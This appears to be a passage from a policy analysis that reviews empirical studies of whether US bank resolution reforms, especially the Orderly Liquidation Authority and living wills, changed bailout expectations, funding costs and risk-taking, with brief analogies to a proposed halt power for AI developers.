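In 2008, the largest firms' spreads rose more than others' when Lehman failed and fell more when the government announced rescues. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve intervened again on a huge scale in March and April 2020, during the pandemic, but Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between how large and small firms' spreads moved. They see this as a sign that the reforms had worked. However, the 2020 measures supported markets broadly, so investors may have thought that all firms were protected.

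Economists had a similar dispute about an earlier law. In 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, named eleven banks as too big to fail, and in 1991 Congress passed an act meant to weaken expectations of bailouts. As Acharya and colleagues recount, Flannery and Sorescu found that lenders ignored differences in risk between banks in 1983 and charged for them by 1991. Morgan and Stiroh then examined the eleven named banks separately and found that their spreads responded less to risk than other banks' did, even after the act. The average response to risk across all banks can therefore increase without changing much at the few banks that matter most.

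### Comparing big banks with smaller ones

In July 2014, while Acharya and colleagues were still finding no effect, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Large Bank Holding Companies*, which reported that many market participants thought the reforms had made a rescue less likely but had not ruled it out. GAO also used 42 statistical models to compare the bond spreads of large and smaller US bank holding companies. It found that large banks had borrowed more cheaply during the crisis. The evidence for more recent years was mixed, but in most models the advantage appeared to have declined or reversed.

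American Banker reported that more than half of the 42 models showed big banks paying more to borrow than smaller ones, and that both critics and supporters of the big banks claimed victory. Senator David Vitter, a critic, said the debate over whether big banks had an advantage was over and only its size was in question. Supporters pointed to the models in which the advantage had become a disadvantage.

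Neither conclusion follows, because an expected bailout can lower a bank's borrowing costs but cannot raise them above those of an equally risky bank that is not expected to get one. If a model shows big banks paying more, something else must explain the gap, such as differences in business or in risk that the model did not capture. Those differences could also hide a subsidy that still exists. GAO warned that its estimates did not separate beliefs about whether a bank would fail from beliefs about whether the government would save it.

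Goldman Sachs' *'Too Big to Fail' From an Economic Perspective* argues that most of the key steps to protect taxpayers from a failing bank, chiefly higher capital requirements, are already in place. Goldman is one of the six banks that Berndt and colleagues studied, and it has an obvious interest in persuading legislators that no subsidy remains, since a subsidy is an argument for taxing big banks, shrinking them or making them hold more capital. Its claim may still be right, but it adds little to what disinterested researchers have found.

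### Measuring default risk from share options

A newer study, *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026), measures the risk of failure differently and reaches a similar conclusion about the direction of change. This University of Pennsylvania job-market paper, which first circulated in 2025, estimates the chance of default from put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price.

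Suppose a bank's shares trade at $40 and someone buys the right to sell one for $5 within the next year. Falasconi assumes that a large bank's shares either stay above some floor or go to zero when the bank defaults. If $5 is below the floor, the option pays $5 in a default and otherwise nothing. An option that costs 10 cents then implies a 2% chance of default (ignoring interest). If a CDS on the same bank costs 0.4% a year, creditors must expect to lose 20% of their money in a default, because 2% × 20% = 0.4%. That 20% reflects both how much they would lose without a rescue and the chance that no rescue comes.

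The assumption can be partly checked. When both sale prices are below the floor, an option to sell at $4 should cost exactly twice as much as one to sell at $2, and Falasconi uses only options whose prices fit that pattern closely.

The sample covers 48 banks between 2000 and 2024. The loss that creditors expected in a default averaged about 11% from 2000 to 2007 and about 21% from 2010 to 2019. Over the same years, the chance of default returned to its pre-crisis level. The increase in expected losses was concentrated among the global systemically important banks. Their creditors expected smaller losses than other banks' creditors before the crisis and larger losses after it. A general problem in the CDS market is therefore an unlikely cause, because it should have affected every bank.

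Higher expected losses could mean that lenders thought rescues had become less likely, or that they expected a failed bank's assets to sell for less. To tell the two apart, Falasconi built a model of how banks choose their debt. In the model, if rescues become less likely, spreads rise but banks cut their borrowing, so defaults become rarer. If the banks' assets get worse, spreads and defaults both rise. How spreads and defaults move together therefore shows how much each cause contributed.

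By this estimate, the average spread of large US banks was 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. Lower bailout probabilities added 28 basis points and weaker assets added 18, while stricter capital requirements subtracted about 12. The bailout probability was about 94% before the crisis, fell to 75%, stayed there through 2013, and then rose gradually to about 85%.

The estimates disagree on the level of bailout expectations much more than on the proportional change:

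| Estimate | Chance of no rescue before the crisis | Chance of no rescue afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 2019 version | 37% | 80% (assumed) | 2.2 times |
| Berndt and colleagues, published version | about 5% | about 13% on average | 2.6 times |
| Falasconi, up to 2013 | about 6% | about 25% | 4 times |
| Falasconi, after the recovery | about 6% | about 15% | 2.5 times |

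Falasconi's 94% estimate of the chance of a rescue is probably too high. Option prices imply that creditors expected to lose 11% of their money in a default. That would put the chance of a rescue at 89% at most, and lower if creditors would have recovered some of their money without one. The model also overstates how likely banks were to default before and during the crisis, which would help to explain the mismatch.

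The studies' disagreement about timing is harder to reconcile. Berndt and colleagues find that the chance of no rescue rose to about 10% after the crisis and later reached as much as 20%. Falasconi estimates that most of the change had happened by 2010 and that confidence in rescues started to return after 2013, just as the FDIC was explaining in detail how it would use OLA. Falasconi suggests that confidence may have returned because of uncertainty about how officials would carry out the plan, and notes that regulators issued final joint guidance on large banks' resolution plans only in 2024.

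The two studies that cover 2020 also reach different conclusions. Falasconi finds that banks' chance of default jumped during the pandemic while their CDS prices hardly moved, which did not happen at companies outside finance. Creditors may briefly have become more confident that the government would protect them. Acharya and colleagues compared large financial firms with small ones, so they would have missed this change if creditors became more confident about both.

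### Whether the banks are riskier than they look

All this depends on the claim that big banks became safer. Their capital ratios rose, but those ratios use accounting values, and share prices are less reassuring. Before the crisis, investors valued large banks' shares at well above the accounting value of their equity, but afterward that premium shrank or vanished.

Sarin and Summers argued in 2016 that the banks had lost franchise value, meaning the worth of a bank's future profits beyond the assets on its books. As Acharya and colleagues summarize the argument, heavier regulation had made banks less profitable, and so less valuable. For example, a bank might increase its book equity from $80 billion to $100 billion while the market value of its equity falls from twice book value to exactly book value. Its cushion, measured at market value, would shrink from $160 billion to $100 billion.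 Lenders who look at market values would charge this bank more even if their expectations about bailouts had not changed.

Atkeson, d'Avernas, Eisfeldt and Weill attribute much of the fall in share values to bailout expectations instead. Shareholders used to benefit from cheap borrowing, so their shares lost value when rescues began to seem less likely. Berndt and colleagues cite Atkeson and colleagues' estimate that this loss reduced the ratio of market to book value by 23%. Either way, a bank whose shares have lost value has a thinner cushion than its capital ratio suggests, so a researcher who relied on capital ratios alone would overestimate the fall in bailout expectations.

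Berndt and colleagues use share prices as well as credit spreads. They calculate distance to default using share prices, so a bank that loses franchise value moves closer to default, and they compare its spread with those of firms at a similar distance. This answers the simplest form of the objection that lost franchise value could explain wider spreads. But they still have to estimate how much of each share price reflects the bailout subsidy, and that estimate depends on the bailout probability they are trying to find.

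Option prices provide more independent evidence against the explanation that big banks had become more likely to fail than before the crisis. If they had, puts that pay out only in a default should have stayed expensive, but Falasconi finds that they did not. The same evidence counts against another explanation, that lenders before 2008 had not imagined a giant bank could fail and Lehman's collapse made them realize it could. In that case, a lasting fear of failure should have shown up in option prices through the 2010s as well as in spreads.

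But option prices can be used to estimate only how likely a bank is to default, not how much creditors would recover if it did. If the bank's loans and securities are worth less than its books suggest, creditors will lose more when it fails and will charge more now. In Falasconi's model, the effect of weaker assets is 18 basis points, more than half the size of the bailout effect. Sarin and Summers may therefore be right that large banks lost value and that this raised their borrowing costs, even if it doesn't explain most of the increase.

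### Why prices cannot single out OLA

Falasconi's estimate of the bailout probability first drops in late 2008, around Lehman's failure, and partly recovers when Congress approves money for rescues. The longer-lasting decline begins in 2009, when the government announced its reform plans, a year before OLA became law. The announcement may have changed beliefs by itself, but lenders had also just seen one large firm fail and many others survive on public money, and the model can't separate the effects of these events. Acharya and colleagues looked for a separate effect in the weeks when the bill was completed and signed, and found none.

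More possible causes appeared after 2010. The biggest banks had to hold more capital, pass regular stress tests, write living wills, and issue long-term debt that would absorb losses. That debt may have convinced lenders that a bank could now fail without a panic, and that officials would therefore let it fail. If so, OLA and the debt requirement would both have contributed, since officials need legal authority to impose those losses. The six banks that Berndt and colleagues studied all came under OLA on the same day, and no similar group of giant US banks stayed outside it for comparison.

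## Studies that try to separate resolution rules from other bank reforms

OLA was one of many changes that large US banks faced in the decade after 2008. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warned in its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) that it could not always trace an outcome to these reforms. Governments had introduced other reforms in parallel, and low interest rates might have affected the same indicators. For the biggest US banks, the main changes were:

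- July 2010: Dodd-Frank becomes law and creates OLA.
- 2011: The Federal Reserve starts annual stress tests, which estimate whether large banks would have enough capital in a severe recession. In October it approves the living-will rule.
- 2012–2013: Large banks file their first living wills.
- 2014: Basel III, a stricter set of international capital standards, starts to take effect in the US.
- 2016: Capital surcharges for global systemically important banks start to take effect.
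- 2019–2022: International minimum requirements for loss-absorbing debt take effect in two stages.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these changes by looking for rules that applied to some banks before others, or only in some countries.

### Living wills and the cost of capital

Only banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to write living wills. Those with at least $250 billion filed in July 2012, those with at least $100 billion a year later, and the rest by December 2013. In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, Cetorelli and Traina (2018) used these differences in which banks had to file and when to test whether living wills made funding more expensive, as would be expected if investors came to think a rescue was less likely. They studied 159 listed US banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to file.

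Cetorelli and Traina measured each bank's cost of capital, the average yearly rate it pays for all its funding, including deposits, other debt and shareholders' money. Interest payments gave them the cost of deposits and debt. Shareholders' returns aren't fixed, so they inferred the expected return from share prices and analysts' profit forecasts. If a share costs $50 and analysts expect it to earn $5 a year indefinitely, buyers are accepting a 10% return. If the price drops to $46.30 and the forecasts stay the same, buyers are demanding 10.8%.

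No exempt bank resembles JPMorgan Chase, so Cetorelli and Traina built a synthetic control for each of the 23 banks, which is an average of exempt banks weighted to track the real bank before the rule took effect. Suppose a large bank's cost of capital was 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8% in the three years before the rule. One exempt bank paid 2.4%, 2.3% and 2.2%, and another paid 1.8%, 1.7% and 1.6%. A blend of one third of the first and two thirds of the second matches the large bank exactly. If the blend's cost later falls to 1.5% while the large bank's falls only to 1.7%, the estimated effect of the rule is an increase of 20 basis points.

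The real weights also account for leverage, asset risk, market value and profitability. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Cetorelli and Traina treated exempt banks as if the rule had applied to them and checked how often they found equally large gaps.

By this method, living wills raised the cost of capital by 22 basis points on average, about a tenth of what the banks paid for their funding. The effect grew in the years after the rule took effect. The cost of equity rose by about 80 basis points, while the cost of deposits did not change measurably. Cetorelli and Traina treat deposits as a placebo test, because insured depositors do not depend on a rescue and a rise in deposit costs would have cast doubt on the method. But the test cannot rule out other reforms as the cause, because stress tests and higher capital requirements should not have made insured deposits more expensive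 either.

The cost of capital rose more at banks that had looked more dangerous to the financial system in 2011, before the rule. Cetorelli and Traina used two measures of that danger, and each explains about a fifth of the differences between banks. To get a yearly total, they multiplied each bank's estimate by its assets and added up the results:

| Bank | Assets in 2011 ($ billion) | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Yearly cost ($ billion) |
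|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,266 | 27 | 6.1 |
| Bank of America | 2,137 | 43 | 9.2 |
| Citigroup | 1,874 | 76 | 14.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 924 | 51 | 4.7 |
| State Street | 216 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Discover Financial | 69 | 88 | 0.6 |
| All 23 banks | | 22 (average) | 41.8 |

Citigroup accounts for a third of the $42 billion. A loss of faith in bailouts does not easily explain some of the other estimates. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon are on the regulators' list of global systemically important banks, yet their costs hardly rose. The biggest rise was at Discover, a mid-sized credit card lender that few people would have expected the government to save.

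Cetorelli and Traina regard 22 basis points as a lower bound because living wills should also make banks safer, which would hide part of the effect (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2018).

Higher capital requirements may have pushed the estimate the other way. Equity supplied about 11% of these banks' funding, so a rise of 80 basis points in its cost adds only about 9 basis points to the average. Part of the remaining increase probably came from banks using more equity, which cost them about 10% a year, compared with about 1% for debt and deposits. By the end of the period, the banks that filed living wills had cut their leverage by about 1.5% relative to their synthetic controls. Moving that much funding from debt to equity would raise the average cost by about 12 basis points, even if investors' expectations of rescues had not changed. This is a rough estimate because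 the fall in leverage came late and each measure had its own synthetic control. Cetorelli and Traina see the lower leverage as a sign that living wills made banks more careful, but regulators were also making the largest banks hold more capital at the time.

The method cannot fully remove the effect of these other rules, because they also applied mainly to the largest banks. In the published version of *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2021), Cetorelli and Traina note that the ten smallest banks subject to the rule had average assets of about $90 billion, while the ten largest exempt banks averaged about $30 billion. So no blend of exempt banks can be as big as Citigroup. The staggered start helps only a little, because the first and last filings were just 17 months apart.

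Cetorelli and Traina also checked new bonds separately, which avoids the problem of the funding mix. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a less affected group. After the living-will announcement, spreads on new debt from the affected banks rose by about 20 basis points relative to those of other US financial firms. This makes it more likely that lenders changed their minds, but not that living wills were the reason.

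### A duty to plan, not a power to seize

Even taken at face value, these results are about living wills. All 23 banks were already subject to OLA when they filed their first plans, which set out how they would go through ordinary bankruptcy, not OLA. The study therefore cannot show that OLA changed anything by itself, or that living wills would have worked without OLA.

If living wills did raise costs, investors were probably responding to preparation they could see. Banks had to publish a substantial part of each plan, and in December 2016 regulators barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying nonbank businesses until it fixed its plan. A comparable rule for AI might require developers to show in advance how they could withdraw a model without cutting off customers who depend on it. The banking evidence supports a halt power combined with such a duty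 more strongly than it supports a halt power alone.

Investors may have been more impressed by the plans than regulators were. *Living Wills Because the Banks Won't* (Better Markets, 2016) reports that in April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC judged the plans of five large banks "not credible": JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. According to Banking Exchange, the agencies found shortcomings in Citigroup's plan but did not object to it, and they did not reach a joint verdict on Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley.

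In Cetorelli and Traina's estimates, the cost of capital rose by an average of 17 basis points at the five banks whose plans failed review and 53 at the three whose plans did not. That would make sense if investors thought a bank with a better plan was less likely to be rescued. But eight banks are too few to confirm this, and nearly all the data predate the verdicts.

### Resolution laws in 19 countries

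*Do Bank Resolution Reforms Reduce the Perception of Too-Big-To-Fail?*, by Giacomini and colleagues, examines the effect of resolution laws themselves. It compares 1,544 listed banks in 19 countries from 2002 to 2021. Eight countries fully adopted resolution laws in that period: the US in 2010, the UK in 2013, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain in 2016, and Canada in 2017. The other eleven, including Japan, Australia and Brazil, did not.

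Giacomini and colleagues base their measure on share returns. Investors who expect a government to protect a bank should accept a lower return on its shares than on other shares with the same risks. If shares with a bank's risk profile normally earn 8% a year and the bank's own shares earn 6%, its abnormal return is minus two percentage points, which they interpret as a sign of an implicit guarantee. They calculated this figure for each bank and year, adjusting for six standard risk factors and the bank's leverage. If investors believe a resolution law makes government protection less likely, the abnormal return should rise.

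At smaller banks it rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to banks in countries without such laws. It did not rise at the five largest banks in each country, and the result was similar for global systemically important banks alone. Smaller banks also moved further from default, by more than half a standard deviation, while large banks moved little. Giacomini and colleagues conclude that resolution laws led investors to believe that governments would let smaller banks fail, but not that they would let large banks fail, even though the laws were mainly meant for large banks. If so, the laws also increased large banks' competitive advantage.

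The difference between the groups was smaller in another of their tests, which used an FSB index of how far each country had carried out its reforms. In that test, the effect on large banks was about half the effect on smaller ones and was statistically significant in some versions. It disappeared when they used only the differences in reform predicted by each country's number of past banking crises.

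### Why share returns and debt prices disagree

Studies of US debt prices suggest that creditors of the largest banks became less confident of a rescue. These findings differ from those of studies of shareholders, partly because rescues usually protect creditors more than shareholders.

Actual share returns are also a noisy guide to the returns that investors expect. Cetorelli and Traina avoided them for this reason, citing the economist Eugene Fama's remark that it takes about 35 years of data to distinguish even the whole stock market's premium from zero. For large banks, Giacomini and colleagues estimate a change of −0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. The 0.8-point rise in the cost of equity that Cetorelli and Traina found would fall within that range. So resolution laws may have affected large banks by an amount too small for the share-return study to detect.

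When shareholders become less confident that a bank would be rescued, its share price drops at once. Its actual return for that year can therefore fall, even though investors will demand a higher return from then on.

Giacomini and colleagues compare large banks in countries that passed resolution laws with large banks in countries that did not. If Lehman's failure made creditors everywhere more nervous about giant banks, that change would affect both groups and so drop out of the comparison. A study that compares US banks before and after 2008 would include it. Both results could therefore be correct if bailout expectations fell but national resolution laws were not the main cause. Giacomini and colleagues may also miss an effect because they treat the American reform as complete in 2010, three years before the FDIC explained how it would use OLA on a giant bank.

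The finding about smaller banks is less certain than it looks. After the reforms, their average abnormal return rose above zero. Losing a guarantee should raise it only to zero, so something else must also have raised their returns. In the US, OLA did not change how the FDIC closes small insured banks. US banks were also recovering from a severe crisis after 2010, while several of the comparison countries had been less badly affected. This recovery could have raised US banks' returns and made them safer even without a resolution law.

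Giacomini and colleagues found an effect of 4.9 percentage points on smaller banks in North America and 2.8 in Europe. They suspect that the wording of the laws contributes to the difference. European governments may use public money to stabilize a bank as a last resort, once its shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8% of its liabilities. US and Canadian law does not explicitly provide for this. An exception written into a standby power may therefore weaken that power before anyone uses it.

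### What happens when a shock arrives

Beck and colleagues, who found that resolution rules may amplify shocks, counted how many of 22 features each country's regime had. The features include the power to replace a bank's managers, the power to set up a bridge bank and the existence of a resolution fund. They also include the adoption of Basel III, so even this index does not completely separate resolution rules from capital rules.

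Beck and colleagues then measured how much each of 760 banks contributed to systemic risk. For example, if a country's banking system loses 5% of its value on the worst day in a hundred in normal conditions, but 7% when a particular bank is in distress, that bank's contribution is two percentage points. They compared each bank's contribution over the 80 days before a shock with its contribution over the seven days after. The shocks were four pieces of bad news, including the Lehman bankruptcy and the 2011 downgrade of US government debt, and three pieces of good news, such as the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to do whatever it took to save the euro.

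During the turmoil around Greece's bailout in May 2010, the average bank's contribution rose by 0.63 points. The increase was about 0.22 points larger in a country with 12 of the features, such as South Korea, than in one with eight, such as Spain. Beck and colleagues found the same pattern for the other bad shocks, and it remained when they excluded American and Japanese banks, which make up a large part of the sample.

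The results differed when the bad news concerned a single bank. Risk rose less at European banks in countries with fuller resolution regimes after Deutsche Bank announced a surprise loss of €6.8 billion in January 2016, but the regime made no significant difference after the sale of Bear Stearns in 2008. This fits the theory that officials can resolve one failing bank but not many at once.

*Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk* provides less evidence about OLA than its title suggests. No country had rules for imposing losses on bondholders (known as bail-in) during the first three bad shocks, and few had them by the fourth. Beck and colleagues also did not test whether resolution rules make banks more careful before a crisis. But they point out that if officials dare not carry out a threat in a general crisis, the threat may also deter banks less in good years.

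### Moving business to weaker regimes

*Bank Resolution, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Systemic Risk* (Altieri and Radev, 2026) uses the same index and finds a benefit from bail-in. It followed 500 listed banking groups in 18 countries from 2000 to 2015. In developed countries, when a parent bank's home country adopted bail-in, the group's contribution to systemic risk at home fell by about 6.8%. This study uses yearly averages, while the earlier one, which Radev also worked on, covers the week after a shock. The two findings are compatible because a resolution regime could reduce risk in ordinary times and still make a panic worse.

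Altieri and Radev also examined June 2009, when the US government proposed the reforms that became Dodd-Frank. They matched American banks that had subsidiaries in countries with weaker resolution rules to similar non-US banks. The American banks' contribution to systemic risk fell by 28%, a year before the law passed. The banks may have been responding to the expected reforms, but US markets were also recovering from the panic at that time, and matching banks by their characteristics may not fully remove the effect of that recovery.

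Systemic risk at home can fall without banks becoming more careful. Altieri and Radev suggest that a group becomes more stable partly because investors expect foreign governments to rescue its subsidiaries. They also found weak statistical evidence that groups moved business abroad. The share of a group's assets held in countries with weaker regimes rose by about half a percentage point for each one-point increase in the home country's resolution index. The AI equivalent would be a developer that responds to a halt power by training its riskiest models in a country without one. A researcher who studied only that developer's conduct at home would mistake this for deterrence.

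In developing countries, stricter home-country rules were associated with more systemic risk. None of the parent banks there were subject to bail-in, so the study provides no evidence on whether bail-in would have reduced that risk.

### The Financial Stability Board's evaluation

The broadest assessment is by the Financial Stability Board (2021), which helped to design the too-big-to-fail reforms it was judging. It concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that investors seemed to find them credible. It acknowledged that the evidence was indirect, because authorities had resolved few banks in the previous decade.

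The FSB's 2020 draft found that systemically important banks' funding advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. This can be consistent with the US studies that find a fall in bailout expectations, because the advantage also depends on how likely lenders think default is. It is roughly the chance of default, times the bailout probability, times the loss without a rescue. Suppose that before 2008 lenders saw a 0.2% yearly chance of default, a 95% chance of a bailout and a 60% loss without one. The advantage was then about 11 basis points. If they later see a 0.4% chance of default, an 80% chance of a bailout and the same 60% loss, it rises to about 19. The FSB itself cautions that asset prices before the crisis did not fully reflect risk.

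The draft also reports that funding advantages tend to be smaller in countries that have carried out more of the resolution reforms. Giacomini and colleagues found the opposite for large banks. The draft's finding is only a correlation, however, and the FSB warns against attributing the fall in funding advantages since 2012 to the reforms.

Hellwig responded to the draft in *Twelve years after the financial crisis*. He agreed that banks were safer but thought the FSB was too optimistic about how close they were to being safe. He believed nobody could yet trust officials to resolve a large bank without great damage to the financial system and the economy. Banks were also still complicated to close. The FSB found that the average global systemically important bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions.

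The FSB's most useful evidence on resolution comes from comparing different debts of the same bank. Investors treat a parent company's bonds as riskier than those of its operating businesses. Loss-absorbing debt also pays more than similar debt that ranks ahead of it, and the gap is wider at riskier banks. Capital requirements and stress tests cannot easily explain these gaps, because both kinds of debt depend on the health of the same group. The gaps imply that investors see some chance that officials will handle a failure much as single point of entry prescribes. But the parent's bondholders would also rank lower in an ordinary bankruptcy, so the gaps show only that investors doubt a full rescue, not that they expect officials to use OLA.

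## Whether banks took less risk after the Orderly Liquidation Authority

Higher borrowing costs make a bank safer only if it responds by taking fewer risks or by funding itself with more of its owners' money. Researchers can look for this in banks' accounts, the volatility of their shares and the loans they approve. The main study of OLA's effect on conduct found that banks took less risk after 2010, except for the very large banks that Congress was most worried about. A later study found that those banks did respond, by building up capital, but its evidence that OLA was the reason is weaker.

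### Groups that the older law did not cover

Researchers studying OLA can't compare affected US financial companies with unaffected ones, because there is no unaffected group. In *Wishful thinking or effective threat?*, Ignatowski and Korte (2014) instead compared banking groups for which the law changed much more with those for which it changed less. The FDIC could already close insured banks under an older law, and OLA extended this power to the rest of the group, such as the parent company and the brokerage.

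*Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?* (Ignatowski and Korte 2013), an earlier presentation of the work, uses Goldman Sachs as the example. On June 30, 2010, three weeks before Dodd-Frank became law, Goldman had about $96 billion of assets in its insured bank and $788 billion in the rest of the group. The FDIC could have taken over only the bank. Three months later it had power over the whole group, which by then had $909 billion in assets. The law added little to the FDIC's power over groups that kept nearly all their assets in an insured bank.

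They counted a group as affected if more than 30% of its assets had been outside the older law, and as unaffected if less than 10% had been. They made the comparison for whole groups and for the individual banks inside them. To check the cutoffs, they also replaced the two categories with the actual share of assets outside the older law, and the results held up.

The "before" period runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the second quarter of 2009, when the Obama administration proposed the reform. The "after" period runs from the third quarter of 2010 to the second quarter of 2012. Ignatowski and Korte left out the year in between. Their method is difference-in-differences, and the number they were after is β in

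risk = bank effects + time effects + β × (after OLA × affected) + controls

The controls include a bank's size, capital, profits, liquidity, deposits and loan quality, and whether it had received government capital during the crisis. If affected and unaffected banks would have changed by the same amount without OLA, β is the effect of OLA.

### What the affected banks did differently

The main risk measure is the z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profits would have to fall to use up its capital:

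z = (capital ratio + return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Ignatowski and Korte report that the z-score of affected banks rose by more than 7% on average after OLA, while that of unaffected banks hardly changed. A bank with capital of 9% of assets and a return of 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5% has a z-score of 20, which a 7% rise would take to 21.4. The bank could achieve this by raising its capital ratio from 9% to 9.7%, or by making its profits slightly steadier. The improvement is real but modest, and it would not have saved a bank that was heading for the losses of 2008.

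Accounting figures can make a bank look safer than it is, so Ignatowski and Korte also used share prices. The weekly returns of affected groups became less volatile relative to those of other groups, which suggests that investors also saw their risk fall. Several measures of the banks' business also shifted toward lower risk, including their holdings of risky securities and trading assets.

Individual mortgages provide stronger evidence because they reflect decisions banks made after the law passed, rather than old assets gradually leaving their books. Affected banks lowered the ratio of loan size to borrower income on new mortgages. (A family that earns $80,000 and borrows $240,000 has a ratio of 3.) A bank that plans to sell a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower repays, but the result held when Ignatowski and Korte accounted for which loans the banks had kept and how much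 each bank securitized.

Loans could also have become smaller because customers were more cautious. To check, the researchers sorted mortgage applications by risk and compared approval rates. After OLA, affected banks became less likely to approve applications, and the drop was larger for riskier applicants. Demand for loans in the different risk ranges did not change systematically between affected and unaffected banks, so the change seems to have come from the lenders.

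### The largest banks did not follow

The largest and most systemically important banks did not show the decrease in risk that other affected banks did. Ignatowski and Korte let the effect of OLA vary with a bank's total assets and found signs that it was weaker or reversed for larger affected banks. They also examined the systemically important banks separately and found no decrease in risk after OLA and a possible increase, though the increase deserves little weight because the group is small.

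Goldman Sachs best illustrates how much the law changed on paper, but banks of its kind show no change in conduct.

Ignatowski and Korte's explanation is that the threat of closure was not credible for the largest banks. Even with a special fund to draw on, closing one could disrupt lending so badly that officials would still prefer a rescue, and the banks knew this. Bond prices are consistent with this explanation. Acharya and colleagues estimate that, before 2012, lenders charged the largest firms little extra for taking risks. That gave those firms little reason to take fewer.

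The study period may also have ended too early to show the law's full effect. The "after" period ended in June 2012, before the first living wills and the FDIC's single-point-of-entry strategy. The result is good evidence that passing the statute did not change giant banks' conduct within two years, but much weaker evidence about OLA's effect once regulators had added living wills and loss-absorbing debt.

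### Prieto's objections

Esteban Prieto of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, discussed Ignatowski and Korte's work when they presented it. In *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?*, he praised the approach as innovative and careful but raised several doubts about whether OLA had caused the change in the banks' behavior.

The most damaging objection is that many US bank holding companies had little reason to expect OLA to apply to them. OLA is only for firms whose failure would threaten financial stability, and Prieto pointed out that many of these companies are far too small for that. He compared the size of those ranked from about 40th to 140th with that of Germany's larger savings banks. If a company of this kind fails, it goes through ordinary bankruptcy, as it would have before 2010. It is unclear why a power that officials would probably never use on such a company should have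 made its managers more careful.

It is hard to explain why many of the banks that responded to OLA were unlikely to face it, when the giants, which were the most likely to face it, did not respond. One possible explanation is that medium-sized banks had also come to expect help. During the crisis the Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into 709 institutions, most of them far smaller than the giants, and a bank that had seen this might have read Dodd-Frank as a sign that such help was over. If so, the banks were responding to the general message of the reform and not to the legal details of OLA, but the comparison between affected and unaffected groups depends on those details.

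Prieto also doubted that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Ignatowski and Korte ran a placebo test with a false start date for OLA and found no significant difference between the groups. This is reassuring, but the period before OLA was very unusual. Affected banks entered it with more risk than the others, and banks hit harder by a crisis often recover more afterward. Ignatowski and Korte therefore also matched affected banks to unaffected ones that had been equally risky beforehand, and found an effect of similar size. The matching answers much of this objection, though two banks can have the same z-score in 2008 for different reasons and recover at different speeds.

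Location could be one such reason. Prieto showed that house prices collapsed in Nevada but held up in North Dakota, and suggested allowing each region its own path over time. The mortgage tests controlled for local economic conditions, but a bank's overall z-score also depends on where it lent.

Prieto also pointed out that banks fail, merge and reorganize, so the groups may not contain the same banks before and after. Ignatowski and Korte found that banks dropping out of the sample did not explain the result. Prieto also wanted all the tests to account for the similarity of a bank's figures from quarter to quarter. Without that correction, eight quarters from the same bank count as eight separate pieces of evidence, and a chance difference can look significant. Ignatowski and Korte had made the correction only as a side check.

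### Other parts of Dodd-Frank

The same act brought in new rules on capital, derivatives and hedge funds, along with the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit. Ignatowski and Korte argue that a rival explanation would have to start at the same time as OLA and affect banks in proportion to their assets not covered by the older law. The Volcker Rule is the most troublesome of the new rules for the study because it comes close to meeting both conditions. It was part of the same act, and groups with many assets outside their insured bank are often the ones that trade most.

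The researchers tested whether the Volcker Rule explained their results by adding each bank's trading assets to the analysis. The estimated effect of OLA stayed about the same, but the estimates for the Volcker Rule were inconsistent, and the researchers were unsure whether trading assets were a good measure of a bank's exposure to the rule. One of their risk measures was the share of trading assets, which the Volcker Rule was meant to reduce, so its decline is weak evidence of OLA's effect. The mortgage results are less open to this objection, because a ban on trading gives a bank no obvious reason to turn down risky home buyers.

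Stress tests are a less likely explanation, because the effect remained when Ignatowski and Korte dropped the banks that had gone through the Federal Reserve's 2009 test. This also confirms that the effect came from banks smaller than the very largest.

### The missing year

Ignatowski and Korte reasonably excluded the period of about thirteen months between Dodd-Frank's proposal and its passage into law. Banks may have started to adjust as soon as they heard of the plan, which would have blurred the comparison between their behavior before and after the law.

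But this means their study cannot detect an anticipation effect of either kind. Affected banks might have cut their risks early, so that the reduction Ignatowski and Korte attribute to the law in force began while it was only a bill. Or they might have made as many risky loans as they could in late 2009 and then let them run off. Either could produce the same z-score in 2012. Finding out whether AI developers would rush ahead of a halt law requires evidence from a period when a law was pending.

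Because of the gap, the estimated effect also includes the effects of every event between mid-2009 and mid-2010 that affected the two groups differently, as Prieto noted. He suggested keeping all the quarters and treating one of them, such as the third quarter of 2009, as the start of the reform. An early start date would also have helped because the administration endorsed the Volcker Rule only in January 2010, so an earlier drop in risk could not easily be a response to it.

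European researchers have faced the same problem. Nobody can tell how much investors had learned about the European Union's resolution law by any given date between its first draft in June 2012 and its passage in April 2014, so Cutura's *Debt Holder Monitoring and Implicit Guarantees* leaves that period out. Altieri and Radev's finding that systemic risk was lower after June 2009 comes closest to direct evidence that banks took less risk, but the end of the panic could also explain it.

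### Owners who expect to lose everything

A bank can also become safer by adding capital without changing its loans. *Bank Bailouts, Bail-ins, or No Regulatory Intervention?* (Berger, Himmelberg and colleagues, 2018) models how a large bank's owners would choose its capital under three regimes, and tests some of the predictions on US banks.

In the bailout regime, officials inject capital worth 2% of the bank's assets when its capital ratio falls to a set level, and take a share of the bank at a fair price. In the bail-in regime, which represents OLA, the owners lose everything at that point and the holders of the bank's junior debt become the new owners. In the third regime, officials do nothing, and a failed bank goes into bankruptcy.

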